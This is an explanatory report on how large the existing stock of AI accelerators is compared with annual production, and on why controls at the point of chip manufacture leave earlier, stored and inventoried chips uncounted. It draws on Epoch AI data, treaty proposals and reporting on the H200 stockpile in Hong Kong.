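# Existing stocks of AI chips and the limits of controls on new production

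## What production-point controls count and what they leave out

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs and Google's TPUs. Governments and researchers who want to limit or monitor AI development often propose controls at the point where firms make, package or first ship these chips. These production-point controls can count new chips, cap their number or withhold them from certain buyers, but they cover only chips that leave the factory after the controls take effect.

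If a production-point control took effect today, inspectors would record every new accelerator as it left the plant, but they would have no record of the millions of chips that had already left. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were already running. Another year of production has since added to the stock.

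A production-point control acts on the flow of new accelerators, meaning the number delivered in a period, usually a quarter or a year. The existing stock is every accelerator already made when the control begins, whether it is running, in storage or in transit. The installed base is the part of that stock running in data centers. How much the existing stock matters depends on the control's purpose.

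### Why computing power, and why the factory

People want to control computing power for two different reasons. The US government restricts exports of AI chips because it does not want rivals, China above all, to build advanced AI with them. Other advocates worry about the technology itself, whoever builds it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs. They argue that nobody yet knows how to make AI safe if it is much smarter than people.

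Both groups chose chips for the same practical reason. AI development needs data, algorithms and computing hardware, and Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge hardware the easiest of the three to govern. Hardware is physical, so inspectors can count it. Data and algorithms are much harder to track, and a developer who says it has not copied a dataset can hardly prove it.

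Analysts usually measure a training run by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A chip's capacity is its speed in FLOP per second, and multiplying that speed by time gives the total. To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, based on its rated speed on 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues instead use its 16-bit speed, 990 trillion operations per second. The two measures agree for the H100, which runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but a chip without that speed-up would score half as high on the 8-bit measure as on the 16-bit one.

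In the draft treaty's worked example, sixteen H100s running 8-bit calculations at half their rated speed need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. The treaty would require approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Chips are easiest to count at the factory because so few factories make them. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators need. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, relies on this concentration and adds that a secret plant for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and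 complex. Scher and colleagues estimate that only two or three plants support the TSMC process behind most AI chips, though they caution that China is developing its own supply chain.

Monitoring what leaves a factory has a precedent in arms control. The 1987 INF treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles, allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile plants. Inspectors could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile. The two sides also destroyed more than 2,600 missiles they already had, a figure that Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, takes from the US Director of National Intelligence. The inspections would have been worth much less if the two sides had kept those missiles.

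### From wafer to data center

An accelerator begins as a pattern on a silicon wafer in a fabrication plant, or fab, most likely one of TSMC's. A memory maker produces stacks of high-bandwidth memory at a separate plant. Technicians test the logic dies cut from the wafer, and a packaging plant joins the good ones to the memory. A server maker then mounts the finished modules, often eight to a machine, and the seller ships the servers to a cloud company, an AI developer or a reseller. Installation can come much later. Epoch AI tries to count chips in its sales data once they are delivered and ready to install, and notes that they may need more time to come online. Once installed, the accelerator runs until it fails or its owner replaces it. It is then resold, stored or scrapped.

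A production-point control can start the count at any step before the sale. Scher and colleagues would start with the fabrication of memory and logic and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. Baker describes instruments on the chip-making machines, checks on a fab's purchases of materials, and continuous monitoring of whatever leaves the site. The starting step determines whether the count includes chips that are half-made when the control takes effect. Inspectors at the fab would miss a logic die that left a week before then, but inspectors at the packaging plant would still catch it.

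From a production count alone, inspectors know that a chip exists and perhaps who ordered it, but not where it goes after it leaves the factory. To track it further, Baker suggests video surveillance in transit and spot checks of serial numbers at data centers, and Scher and colleagues would track every sale and transfer until a declared facility has installed the chip. These measures can work for new chips because each one has a record from the time it is made, so somebody can notice if it goes missing. Older chips left the factory before the records began, so they are unrecorded even though nobody diverted them.

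*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that tracks each chip from fabrication through deployment to destruction, and compares it to the accounting of nuclear material. Baker explains that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to declare all the nuclear material on their territory, including what they held before inspections began. For this comparison to hold, a chip registry that begins with fabrication would also need a declaration of the chips already in use.

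It helps to have names for the result. A covered chip is one that an agreement's records include, through a count at production or a later declaration. An undeclared chip exists but is missing from those records. (The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses "covered chip cluster" in another sense, for any connected or co-located group of chips above 16 H100e, whether or not its owner has reported it.)

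### Slowing growth, capping the total, knowing where the chips are

People who favor controls on production have at least three aims in mind, and existing chips get in the way of each to a different degree. A line of bookkeeping makes the difference visible:

total computing power = existing stock + chips made since the control began − chips retired

A production-point control sets the middle term and nothing else.

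Controlling new production is enough if the aim is to slow growth. A control that halves production halves the number of chips added that year, however many already exist. The existing chips keep working, but they do not weaken the control, and a large stock makes each new batch a smaller percentage increase.

Capping the total is harder. With 20 million H100e in existence, a coalition that wanted to cap the world's total at 15 million could close every fab and still be 5 million over. The total would then fall only as fast as chips retire. A production control can hold a cap set above the existing stock, provided somebody knows how large the stock is, since an error of two million in the starting figure becomes an error of two million in the total. Retirements also need to be verified. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until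 inspectors certify its destruction. The treaty also permits yearly production limits meant to allow for the replacement of aging chips and modest expansion, and setting those limits correctly depends on accurate retirement figures.

At first, a production count is less useful for knowing where all chips are than for its other aims. Unless older chips are declared, the records cover none of the world's accelerators on the first day. Each month of counting adds new chips to the records, but the number of undeclared chips falls only when owners report them, inspectors find them, or they wear out.

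### How the main proposals treat chips made earlier

Much of the literature on verification depends on a complete list of chips. In Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), inspectors draw a random sample from a developer's chips and check that none took part in a forbidden training run. Inspectors can't learn about unlisted chips from this sample, so Shavit also requires a check on chip ownership, without which a developer could buy chips covertly and train on them undetected. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that checks on how chips are used work only as far as monitoring covers the total stock, and it leaves the question of how much monitoring might cover to other work.

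Baker comes closer to addressing existing stocks. The hypothetical treaty in that study requires states to report the existence, location, specifications and serial identifiers of cutting-edge AI chips and of the machines that make them. This duty appears to include chips made before the treaty. But the plan for checking the reports relies largely on identifying the ways a chip could reach an undeclared site and closing each one: under-reported output, hidden machines in a known fab, a secret fab, theft from a data center or a shipment, and faked scrapping. A chip already at an undeclared site when the treaty began would have taken none of these routes, so Baker falls back on satellite images, monitoring of equipment purchases, and inspections of suspicious places.

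Those are searches, and searches have a mixed record in nuclear nonproliferation. Baker recounts that the original inspections, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although every weapons program involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes inspecting chip plants to establish how many chips each one makes, using floor area and the number of lithography machines to set a rough upper bound. The only way it lists to evade these inspections is concealed manufacturing. It lists "use of older chips" instead as a way to evade customs data, though older chips escape a factory count just as well. The paper returns to older chips when it discusses built-in monitoring features, which the "legacy hardware" in circulation lacks, and suggests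 retrofitting these chips or phasing them out. Neither remedy does much about hidden chips, because nobody can retrofit a chip they can't find, and an owner who has hidden chips is unlikely to join a phase-out. Scher and colleagues likewise observe that plans for retrofitting seem to rest on the unstated assumption that somebody has located the chips.

Harack and colleagues write that states must negotiate whether an agreement covers only new AI hardware, older AI hardware too, or even gaming GPUs. Exempting weaker hardware leaves a significant share of AI work ungoverned, at least initially, but makes the agreement much easier to carry out, and negotiators could start with the newest chips and widen the scope later. If a perfect verification system covered 80 percent of a state's hardware, they think the level of concern about the other 20 percent would depend on the agreement's political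 purpose. They also think that tracking a substantial and growing portion of the world's chips could be quite valuable even with many untracked ones "in the wild".

Scher and colleagues reject that measure, at least for their own purpose. They answer the objection that new chips will soon far outnumber the old ones by arguing that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not only from their share. If a million H100e go unmonitored while the world's total grows from 20 million to 100 million, their share drops from 5 percent to 1 percent, but they can still train whatever they could before. They can even train something better, because improved algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

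Most of the disagreement goes away once the aim of the controls is specified. A government that wants to slow an industry, or to see most of what it does, can tolerate an uncounted share of chips that shrinks over time. That share is still a problem for a treaty that forbids training runs above a certain size, because a single hidden cluster could be used to violate the treaty if it were large enough.

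Some proposals therefore address existing chips separately. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose locating chips at an initial point in time, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring fabs, and monitoring them from then on. Of these methods, only declarations and inspections can locate chips already in use. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to identify stockpiles now, at home and abroad, and proposes built-in location tracking only for the next generation of chips. It warns that stockpiles become harder to identify as sellers spread chips among many small buyers.

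The draft treaty of 2025 distinguishes most explicitly between new and existing chips. One article puts new chips under monitoring from fabrication to installation. Another gives each country 120 days to find every group of chips above 16 H100e on its territory, move it into declared facilities and file a register of types, quantities, locations and, where available, serial numbers. Each country must then update its register at least every 90 days. Smaller groups, worth up to about $500,000 at 2025 prices, may stay where they are as long as nobody combines them. Scher and colleagues do not expect voluntary declarations to suffice, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was holding chips back. They also concede that a government could sabotage the search on its own territory, in which case the other parties would have to rely on intelligence and short-notice inspections.

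## How large the existing stock is beside a year's production

By the end of September 2026, chip companies had sold AI accelerators with a combined capacity of roughly 40 million H100e, about 25 million of it in the preceding twelve months. The existing stock equals a little over a year and a half of production at that pace. Both sales figures are extrapolations from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which puts cumulative sales at about 16 million H100e in September 2025 and 20 million in December 2025.

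The growth rate also comes from Epoch AI, which finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or 26 percent a quarter. If sales grew at that rate from the 4 million H100e sold in the last quarter of 2025, companies sold another 19 million by September 2026, bringing the stock to 39 million. If sales in the first three quarters of 2026 were instead 2.5 times the roughly 9 million sold in the same quarters of 2025, the stock reached 43 million. The second estimate is higher because sales in the last quarter of 2025, going by the rounded totals, fell short of the trend. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times over a year, and applying that growth to the September 2025 stock gives 42 million. If the trend holds through December, the stock will end 2026 at around 50 million.

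| Date and measure | Existing stock | Sold in the preceding four quarters | Stock divided by annual sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, in H100e | 16.5 million | 11.6 million | 1.4 |
| September 2025, in chips | 19.3 million | 10.2 million | 1.9 |
| December 2025, in H100e | 20 million | 13 million | 1.5 |
| September 2026, in H100e (extrapolated) | 40 million | 25 million | 1.6 |

The September 2025 rows are sums from the chip-by-chip sales table that Epoch AI compiled in January 2026. The total is slightly above 16 million because the table predates a downward revision to the count of one Amazon chip.

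### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Chipmakers rarely publish how many accelerators they sell. But Nvidia, whose chips supply over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, publishes its quarterly revenue from computing hardware, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate the number of chips sold from that revenue. Epoch AI subtracts revenue from software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each model's revenue by its average price.

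Nvidia's first quarter with large sales of Blackwell, the generation of chips after Hopper (which includes the H100), ended on 26 January 2025. Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue that quarter. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 33 percent of sales, which implies total sales of roughly $33 billion. Software and cloud services account for 1 to 5 percent, leaving about $32 billion of hardware. Another 13 percent or so came from the H20, a much weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. The rest came from the H100 and its close relative, the H200.

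| Chip | Share of hardware revenue | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 (Blackwell) | 33% | $10.6 billion | $37,200 | 284,000 | 2.53 | 718,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 54% | $17.3 billion | $28,200 | 613,000 | 1 | 613,000 |
| H20 | 13% | $4.2 billion | $12,200 | 341,000 | 0.15 | 51,000 |
| Total | 100% | $32 billion | | 1.24 million | | 1.38 million |

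Finally, Epoch AI assigns the chips to calendar quarters. Nvidia's fiscal quarter began in 2024 and ended in 2025, so Epoch AI assumes a constant rate of sales and divides the chips by date. About 71 percent of the quarter fell in 2024, so it counts about 202,000 of the 284,000 Blackwell chips in that year. The January table lists 201,000, with a 90 percent interval from 172,000 to 235,000.

Most of that interval comes from uncertainty about the price. Nvidia does not publish its prices, and reports put the B200 at anywhere from $33,000 to $42,000. The same revenue corresponds to 320,000 chips at the lower price and 251,000 at the higher one. Nvidia also sells some of its GPUs inside complete servers, so part of its computing revenue comes from other components. One breakdown of an eight-GPU H100 server found that it sold for about 38 percent more than the GPUs alone. But most buyers get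 their servers from other firms, such as Dell and Supermicro, and Epoch AI widens its price ranges to allow for the servers Nvidia sells itself.

The researchers use different methods for the other big makers. Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders production from TSMC. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of revenue from AI semiconductors in its 2024 fiscal year and told investors that custom accelerators made up 65 to 70 percent of that. After subtracting the roughly $1 billion that Meta spent with Broadcom, the researchers attribute $7 to $7.5 billion to Google. Converting this revenue into a number of chips requires a price per chip. TPUs have no list price, so the researchers estimate one from the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging plus Broadcom's profit margin of around 60 percent. For the TPU v6e, which costs $1,600 to $1,900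 to make, this gives a price to Google of $3,400 to $5,000.

The Huawei estimate combines analysts' counts, which differ widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 of Huawei's Ascend accelerators for 2025, while the US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Each Ascend equals less than one H100e in computing power, so even the higher count makes little difference to the world total.

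### How far to trust the total

A disclosure by Nvidia provides one direct check on the revenue model. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding sales to China. He counted each of the two dies in a Blackwell package as a GPU, so the Blackwell total is 3 million packages. The revenue model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, which is 8 percent too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell packages, which is 15 percent too low.

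The Hopper half of this check is not fully independent, because Epoch AI raised the Hopper prices in its model for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's statement. Huang said those 4 million chips brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. The model attributes about $126 billion in revenue to Hopper, which would mean about 5 million chips at that price. Using higher prices lowered the count and brought it closer to Huang's.

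The Blackwell gap is a better guide to the model's accuracy. Epoch AI suggests it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, set Blackwell prices too high, or overlooked sales of cheaper Blackwell versions. If Huang's numbers are right and every Blackwell sold was full-strength, Nvidia had sold about 900,000 H100e more than the model shows, which would raise the world total by about 5 percent. If some were cheaper versions, the increase would be smaller because those chips are slower.

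In early January 2026, the estimate for Trainium2, Amazon's main accelerator, was 2.5 million chips. In February, Amazon said it had 1.4 million. The estimate, which was based on satellite images of data centers, company statements and analysts' guesses, was 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Because a Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's rated speed, the error was roughly 740,000 H100e, less than 4 percent of the world's stock at the time.

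According to Epoch AI, most of the 90 percent intervals for a single chip in a single quarter extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The total is probably more accurate, because Nvidia accounts for most of it and Nvidia's figures are the best supported. The ratio of stock to annual production should be more accurate still. If every estimate were 20 percent too high, correcting them would reduce the stock and the year's sales by the same proportion, leaving the ratio unchanged. The ratio would change only if the percentage errors differed between old and new chips.

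The data are thinnest for old chips. The series begins in 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for everyone else, but the late start has little effect on the total. In Epoch AI's January table, Amazon, AMD and Huawei together account for about 25 percent of the capacity sold in the first quarter of 2024, somewhat less after the Trainium2 correction. If they had also supplied a quarter of everything sold in 2022 and 2023, the missing chips would amount to about 500,000 H100e, or 3 percent of the stock in September 2025. Epoch AI also considers the late start harmless, but its reason is that the other makers supplied less than 10 percent of production in early 2024, which its own table does not support.

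Nvidia's sales before 2022 matter even less. The total computing power of its chips has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, all the chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2021 add up to around 200,000 H100e.

The count also leaves out several smaller lines of accelerators, including Intel's Gaudi, Microsoft's Maia, Meta's MTIA and the chips of the startups Groq and Cerebras. It excludes gaming GPUs, which some people use for AI, and chips that companies have made but not yet sold, which are also part of the existing stock.

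Epoch AI adds up sales without subtracting chips that have failed or been scrapped, so its total overstates the working stock. It expects the effect to be small, and its table supports that. Even if every accelerator sold before 2024 had been retired by September 2025, the stock would have been 1.6 million H100e smaller, a reduction of under 10 percent, and many of those chips were surely still running. The omission will matter more as the many chips sold in 2024 and 2025 reach the end of their service lives.

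The gap between chips sold and chips running is larger than any of these. The figure of 16 million running at the end of 2025 is based on the assumption that a chip starts operating one quarter after it is sold. Epoch AI calculates that with a delay of two quarters, only 12 million would have been running. The difference is this large because sales are growing so fast that a single quarter accounts for a fifth of all the chips ever sold. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. But the full delay can be longer than the installation time, because Nvidia often books a sale when it delivers chips to a server maker, some time before they reach the data center.

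### Why most of the stock is new

The stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the computing power sold by December was less than a year old. The January table allows a finer breakdown by age for the stock of September 2025.

| Time since sale | H100e | Share of H100e | Chips | Share of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 11.6 million | 70% | 10.2 million | 53% |
| 1 to 2 years | 3.9 million | 24% | 6.8 million | 35% |
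| Over 2 years | 1.0 million | 6% | 2.3 million | 12% |

About 94 percent of the computing power was under two years old. Adding the missing early sales figures for Amazon, AMD and Huawei would lower this share by a few percentage points at most.

A short piece of algebra connects growth with the ratio. Suppose annual sales grow by a constant factor *g*, and call the latest year's sales *F*. The year before, companies sold *F/g*, the year before that *F/g²*, and so on. All of these add up to

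stock = *F* × *g*/(*g* − 1)

When *g* is 3.3, the stock equals 1.43 years of production, and when *g* is 2.5, it equals 1.67 years. The formula assumes that growth has been steady for a long time. Growth has not been steady, but the formula still fits the data quite well. Epoch AI found that quarterly sales grew by a factor of 3.3 a year from 2022 through 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 2.7 to 4.1, and the ratio of the stock to a year's production was 1.4 in September 2025. That period included 2023, when H100 sales surged after the release of ChatGPT and quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold. Since 2024, growth has been 2.5 times a year, a doubling every nine months, and the extrapolated ratio has risen slightly to 1.6.

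Slower growth therefore makes the existing stock larger relative to production. If annual production stopped growing, the ratio of stock to production would rise by one each year until retirements matched production. Epoch AI does not find the hints of a further slowdown statistically significant and thinks they may reflect a lull between product generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its next chips, called Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from them by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

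Higher spending explains only part of the growth. In constant dollars, Epoch AI's quarterly spending figures add up to about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, an increase of 63 percent. Each dollar also bought 91 percent more performance in 2025 than in 2024, on a measure that differs slightly from H100e. Earlier purchases therefore make up a larger share of the stock when it is measured in dollars, as a tax authority or lender might measure it, than when it is measured in operations per second. Total spending from 2023 through 2025 was about 1.8 times that of 2025 alone.

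All these ratios compare the stock with the previous year's production, but the coming year's production matters more to someone deciding whether to control it. The stock is much smaller by that comparison. In September 2024 it was 5 million H100e, or about 1.3 times the previous year's production. Over the next twelve months companies sold 11.6 million, more than twice everything they had sold before. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, companies will sell over 60 million H100e in the twelve months after September 2026, against an existing stock of 40 million. The stock would then equal about eight months of production at that year's average rate.

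Both sides of the argument over production controls can cite these figures. In its first year, a halt would prevent the production of more computing power than the world now has, provided that growth would otherwise have continued. It would also leave 40 million H100e in place, twice the amount at the end of 2025.

### Counting chips instead of computing power

Inspectors would check individual chips, each with its own serial number. Measured by number of chips rather than H100e, the stock is older and larger relative to production. In September 2025 it equaled 1.9 years of production by chip count and 1.4 years by H100e.

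The difference arises because newer accelerators are more powerful. Nvidia's B300, the later of the two main Blackwell chips, has about 2.5 H100e of capacity. An H20 has 0.15, and a TPU v5e, a small Google chip that Broadcom delivered in large numbers during 2024, has 0.2. Chips sold in the year to September 2025 averaged 1.1 H100e each, compared with about 0.5 for those sold earlier.

Google's recent purchases are an extreme case of computing power growing faster than the number of chips. The January table shows Broadcom supplying about 780,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2025, with a combined capacity of 800,000 H100e. A year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, it shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs with a capacity of 2 million H100e. An inspector counting chips at the packaging plant would have recorded almost no growth, though the computing power shipped per quarter had risen 2.5-fold.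 A limit on the number of chips would not prevent such growth, because chipmakers could meet it by making each chip more powerful.

Inspectors registering existing chips would cover the most computing power for their effort by starting with the 2.3 million Blackwell GPUs, which made up 12 percent of the chips sold by September 2025 but 35 percent of the computing power. The remaining 17 million chips would take much longer to register, and they still amounted to nearly 11 million H100e.

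H100e is only one way of weighting chips. A chip that runs a finished model needs fast memory and fast links to other chips as well as fast arithmetic. By Li's index, which accounts for memory and communication, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year that 8-bit capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. If that growth were steady, the formula above would put the stock at 1.3 years of production. Older chips make up a smaller share of the world's capacity to run agents than of its arithmetic capacity. A treaty that limits the size of training runs in FLOP has more reason to measure the stock by arithmetic capacity.

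### Who owns the stock, and in which countries it is

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter, or 5 million H100e, and Meta had 2.3 million. A declaration of existing chips could therefore cover most of the world's AI computing power with five sets of company records, all held in the United States.

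The other 29 percent came to about 5.8 million H100e, more than the entire world had in September 2024. When the five companies held 63 percent, the world's stock was around 2.5 million H100e, and less than a million of that belonged to others. The amount owned by others grew about sixfold even as the five companies' share rose.

Some of the remainder belongs to specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, the AI developer xAI, and Chinese technology companies. But a significant minority of the world's stock falls under "Other" in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A search for existing chips would be slowest there, because the category includes many buyers about whom little is public. The Chinese category covers only legal sales and domestic chips. It omits smuggled chips, for which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e through 2025.

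The companies that use AI chips often do not own them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e and Anthropic probably to more than a million, but both rented nearly all of this computing power from cloud companies, which the data list as the owners. Listing chips by owner suits a hardware registry, since the owner knows the serial numbers and the building. It is less useful for detecting forbidden training runs, which requires knowing which customer was using the chips and for what. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power, including the labs inside Google and Meta, used less than half of the world's total.

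Ownership does not show where chips are located either, since American cloud companies build data centers abroad and Chinese companies rent capacity outside China. Epoch AI works out each country's share from customs records and estimates of domestic production. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. At those shares, a stock of 40 million H100e would include about 29 million in the United States, 4 million in China and 7 million elsewhere.

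An agreement between the United States and China alone would therefore cover about four-fifths of the stock, if both governments declared everything on their territory. Customs records can show which country a shipment entered but not which building it went to. Epoch AI keeps a public directory of large AI data centers, compiled partly from satellite images, but as of early 2026 the listed sites held only a minority of the world's estimated stock.

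## Chips and parts held outside working data centers

Some accelerators are not in a data center, so no directory of sites could list them. The trend that puts the existing stock at 40 million H100e in September 2026 implies that companies sold about 8 million of those in the last three months. If a chip starts running one quarter after its sale, as Epoch AI assumes, all 8 million were still in transit, in storage or in servers not yet switched on. With a delay of two quarters, the figure is about 14 million.

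Makers also hold unsold finished chips, and parts that will later become chips. The table shows which of these items inspectors would count from each of three places: a foundry (a fab that makes chips to other companies' designs, as TSMC does), a packaging plant, and the point where the chip's maker first sells it.

| Item on the first day | Count at the foundry | Count at packaging | Count at first sale |
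|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's chip in a warehouse | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Customer's server without power | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Chip that a server maker has bought | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Finished chip in its maker's inventory | Missed | Missed | Seen |
| Processor die awaiting packaging | Missed | Seen | Seen |
| Stored high-bandwidth memory | Missed | Seen once it joins a processor | Seen as part of a chip |

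Customs officers could see any of these items, but only if it later crossed a border that they watched.

### 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

In early November 2026, about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. Two unnamed people gave that figure to Reuters, whose story AsiaOne ran as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so these chips equal about 600,000 H100e. That is 1.5 percent of the world's stock, or about a week of world production at that autumn's pace. The chips would add about 15 percent to China's stock of roughly 4 million H100e.

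The chips were stuck because two governments had to approve them and only the United States had done so on a large scale. It had barred H200 exports to China until President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the chips, with 25 percent of each sale going to the US Treasury. By May 2026 it had licensed about ten firms, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying Financial Times reporting, puts the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per firm, which would let ten firms buy up to a million in total.

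Chinese regulators allowed far fewer. Every purchase needed separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency. AsiaOne, citing the Information, reported that officials told companies in July they could get permission for limited numbers of H200s to train models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for running finished models. The government did not want the country to depend more on American technology.

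ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in the summer. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each firm's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Regulators pointed buyers toward Hong Kong, but Tom's Hardware noted that Hong Kong cannot supply the electricity to run so many chips. A company that followed the instruction would therefore own chips it could not use.

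Most of the stockpile probably arrived in the second half of the year. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported that the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in mid-July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. The Financial Times wrote in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers. Many of those are probably the same chips as the ones in the stockpile, though neither report alone establishes that.

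Nvidia's accounts suggest that it had not yet sold most of the 600,000 chips. At Epoch AI's estimated average price of $28,200 for an H100 or H200 in early 2025, they would bring in about $17 billion. Nvidia's revenue forecast for the quarter ending 25 October assumed no sales of data-center computing hardware to China, and its reported revenue of $115.8 billion was only $7.8 billion above the forecast's midpoint. If the chips were still unsold, the estimate of 40 million H100e does not include them.

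A count that began in November at TSMC or at a packaging plant would have missed the entire stockpile. A count at first sale might have included it if Nvidia still owned it. Otherwise, the border was the last control point, and three people told Reuters that small quantities were already crossing it through intermediaries and indirect routes. Sellers had a strong incentive to try, because by the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier.

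Chips blocked by an export control can also be sold elsewhere, which leaves the world's total unchanged. In the spring of 2025, new US export limits blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, and Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the following quarter. But Nvidia (2025) then reported selling about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. At Epoch AI's estimated price of $12,200 each, that was about 53,000 chips, with the combined computing power of about 8,000 H100s.

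### Servers waiting for power

A buyer who receives chips on time may still have nowhere to run them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a podcast interview in autumn 2025 that the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in because it was short of finished buildings with power. He did not say how many such chips it had.

Nvidia has since treated buildings and electricity as a limit on its growth. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, the company warned that a shortage of data centers, energy or capital could reduce its future revenue. Six months later, its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* called land, power and building shells "the next critical phase" of construction. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in support of a campus in Ohio, where OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts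 of capacity. Each generation of hardware there could include 1.5 million GPUs, but Nvidia does not expect the first buildings to be ready until its 2029 fiscal year, which begins in early 2028.

Evidence also suggests that few chips sit unused for long. On Nvidia's November 2026 earnings call (Chinese transcript in Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会*, 2026), the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia hardware was running at full capacity at every cloud company it served. Customers renewing long rental contracts for Hopper chips were paying up to twice the original price, income that owners give up if they leave a chip in its box. Nvidia also considers whether a customer has a site ready and funding in place when deciding who gets scarce chips first.

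Kress was describing chips already in use, and Nvidia benefits when investors believe demand is strong. Still, if Nvidia ships first to customers with finished buildings, fewer chips should end up waiting for power. Most of the 8 million H100e sold in the summer of 2026 were probably being shipped or installed as normal, with an unknown minority held up for longer.

Unpowered servers are harder to find than running ones. They draw no electricity and give off no heat, so an analyst looking for busy substations or cooling equipment would miss them. Inspectors would need the owner's declaration, a sales record or a visit to the warehouse.

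### Inventories at Nvidia and the server makers

On 26 July 2026 Nvidia held inventory worth $31.6 billion, up from $25.8 billion in April and $21.4 billion in January. Nvidia attributes the latest increase to preparations to launch Vera Rubin in the following quarter.

Companies normally value inventory at what they paid for it, which for Nvidia is far below the selling price. The goods it sold in the July quarter cost it $24.1 billion, so the inventory equaled nearly four months of sales at that pace. But only part of it was finished chips. Of April's $25.8 billion, OpenCapital's *Raw materials* lists $6.65 billion as raw materials, up 75 percent in one quarter. The other $19 billion or so was finished or partly finished goods, including networking equipment and products for gaming and workstations.

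Nvidia's $19 billion inventory was a little less than the cost of everything it sold in the April quarter, when its accelerator sales probably totaled more than 3 million H100e. If accelerators made up about the same share of inventory as of sales, Nvidia was holding around 3 million H100e in finished or partly finished form. This estimate could easily be off by a million in either direction, because the accounts record partly finished chips at only part of their final cost. The inventory is still several times the Hong Kong pile, and the sales figures include none of it.

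Chips at server makers such as Dell and Supermicro have usually already left Nvidia's inventory and entered Epoch AI's count. Inspectors at the assembly plant could record them as the finished servers leave.

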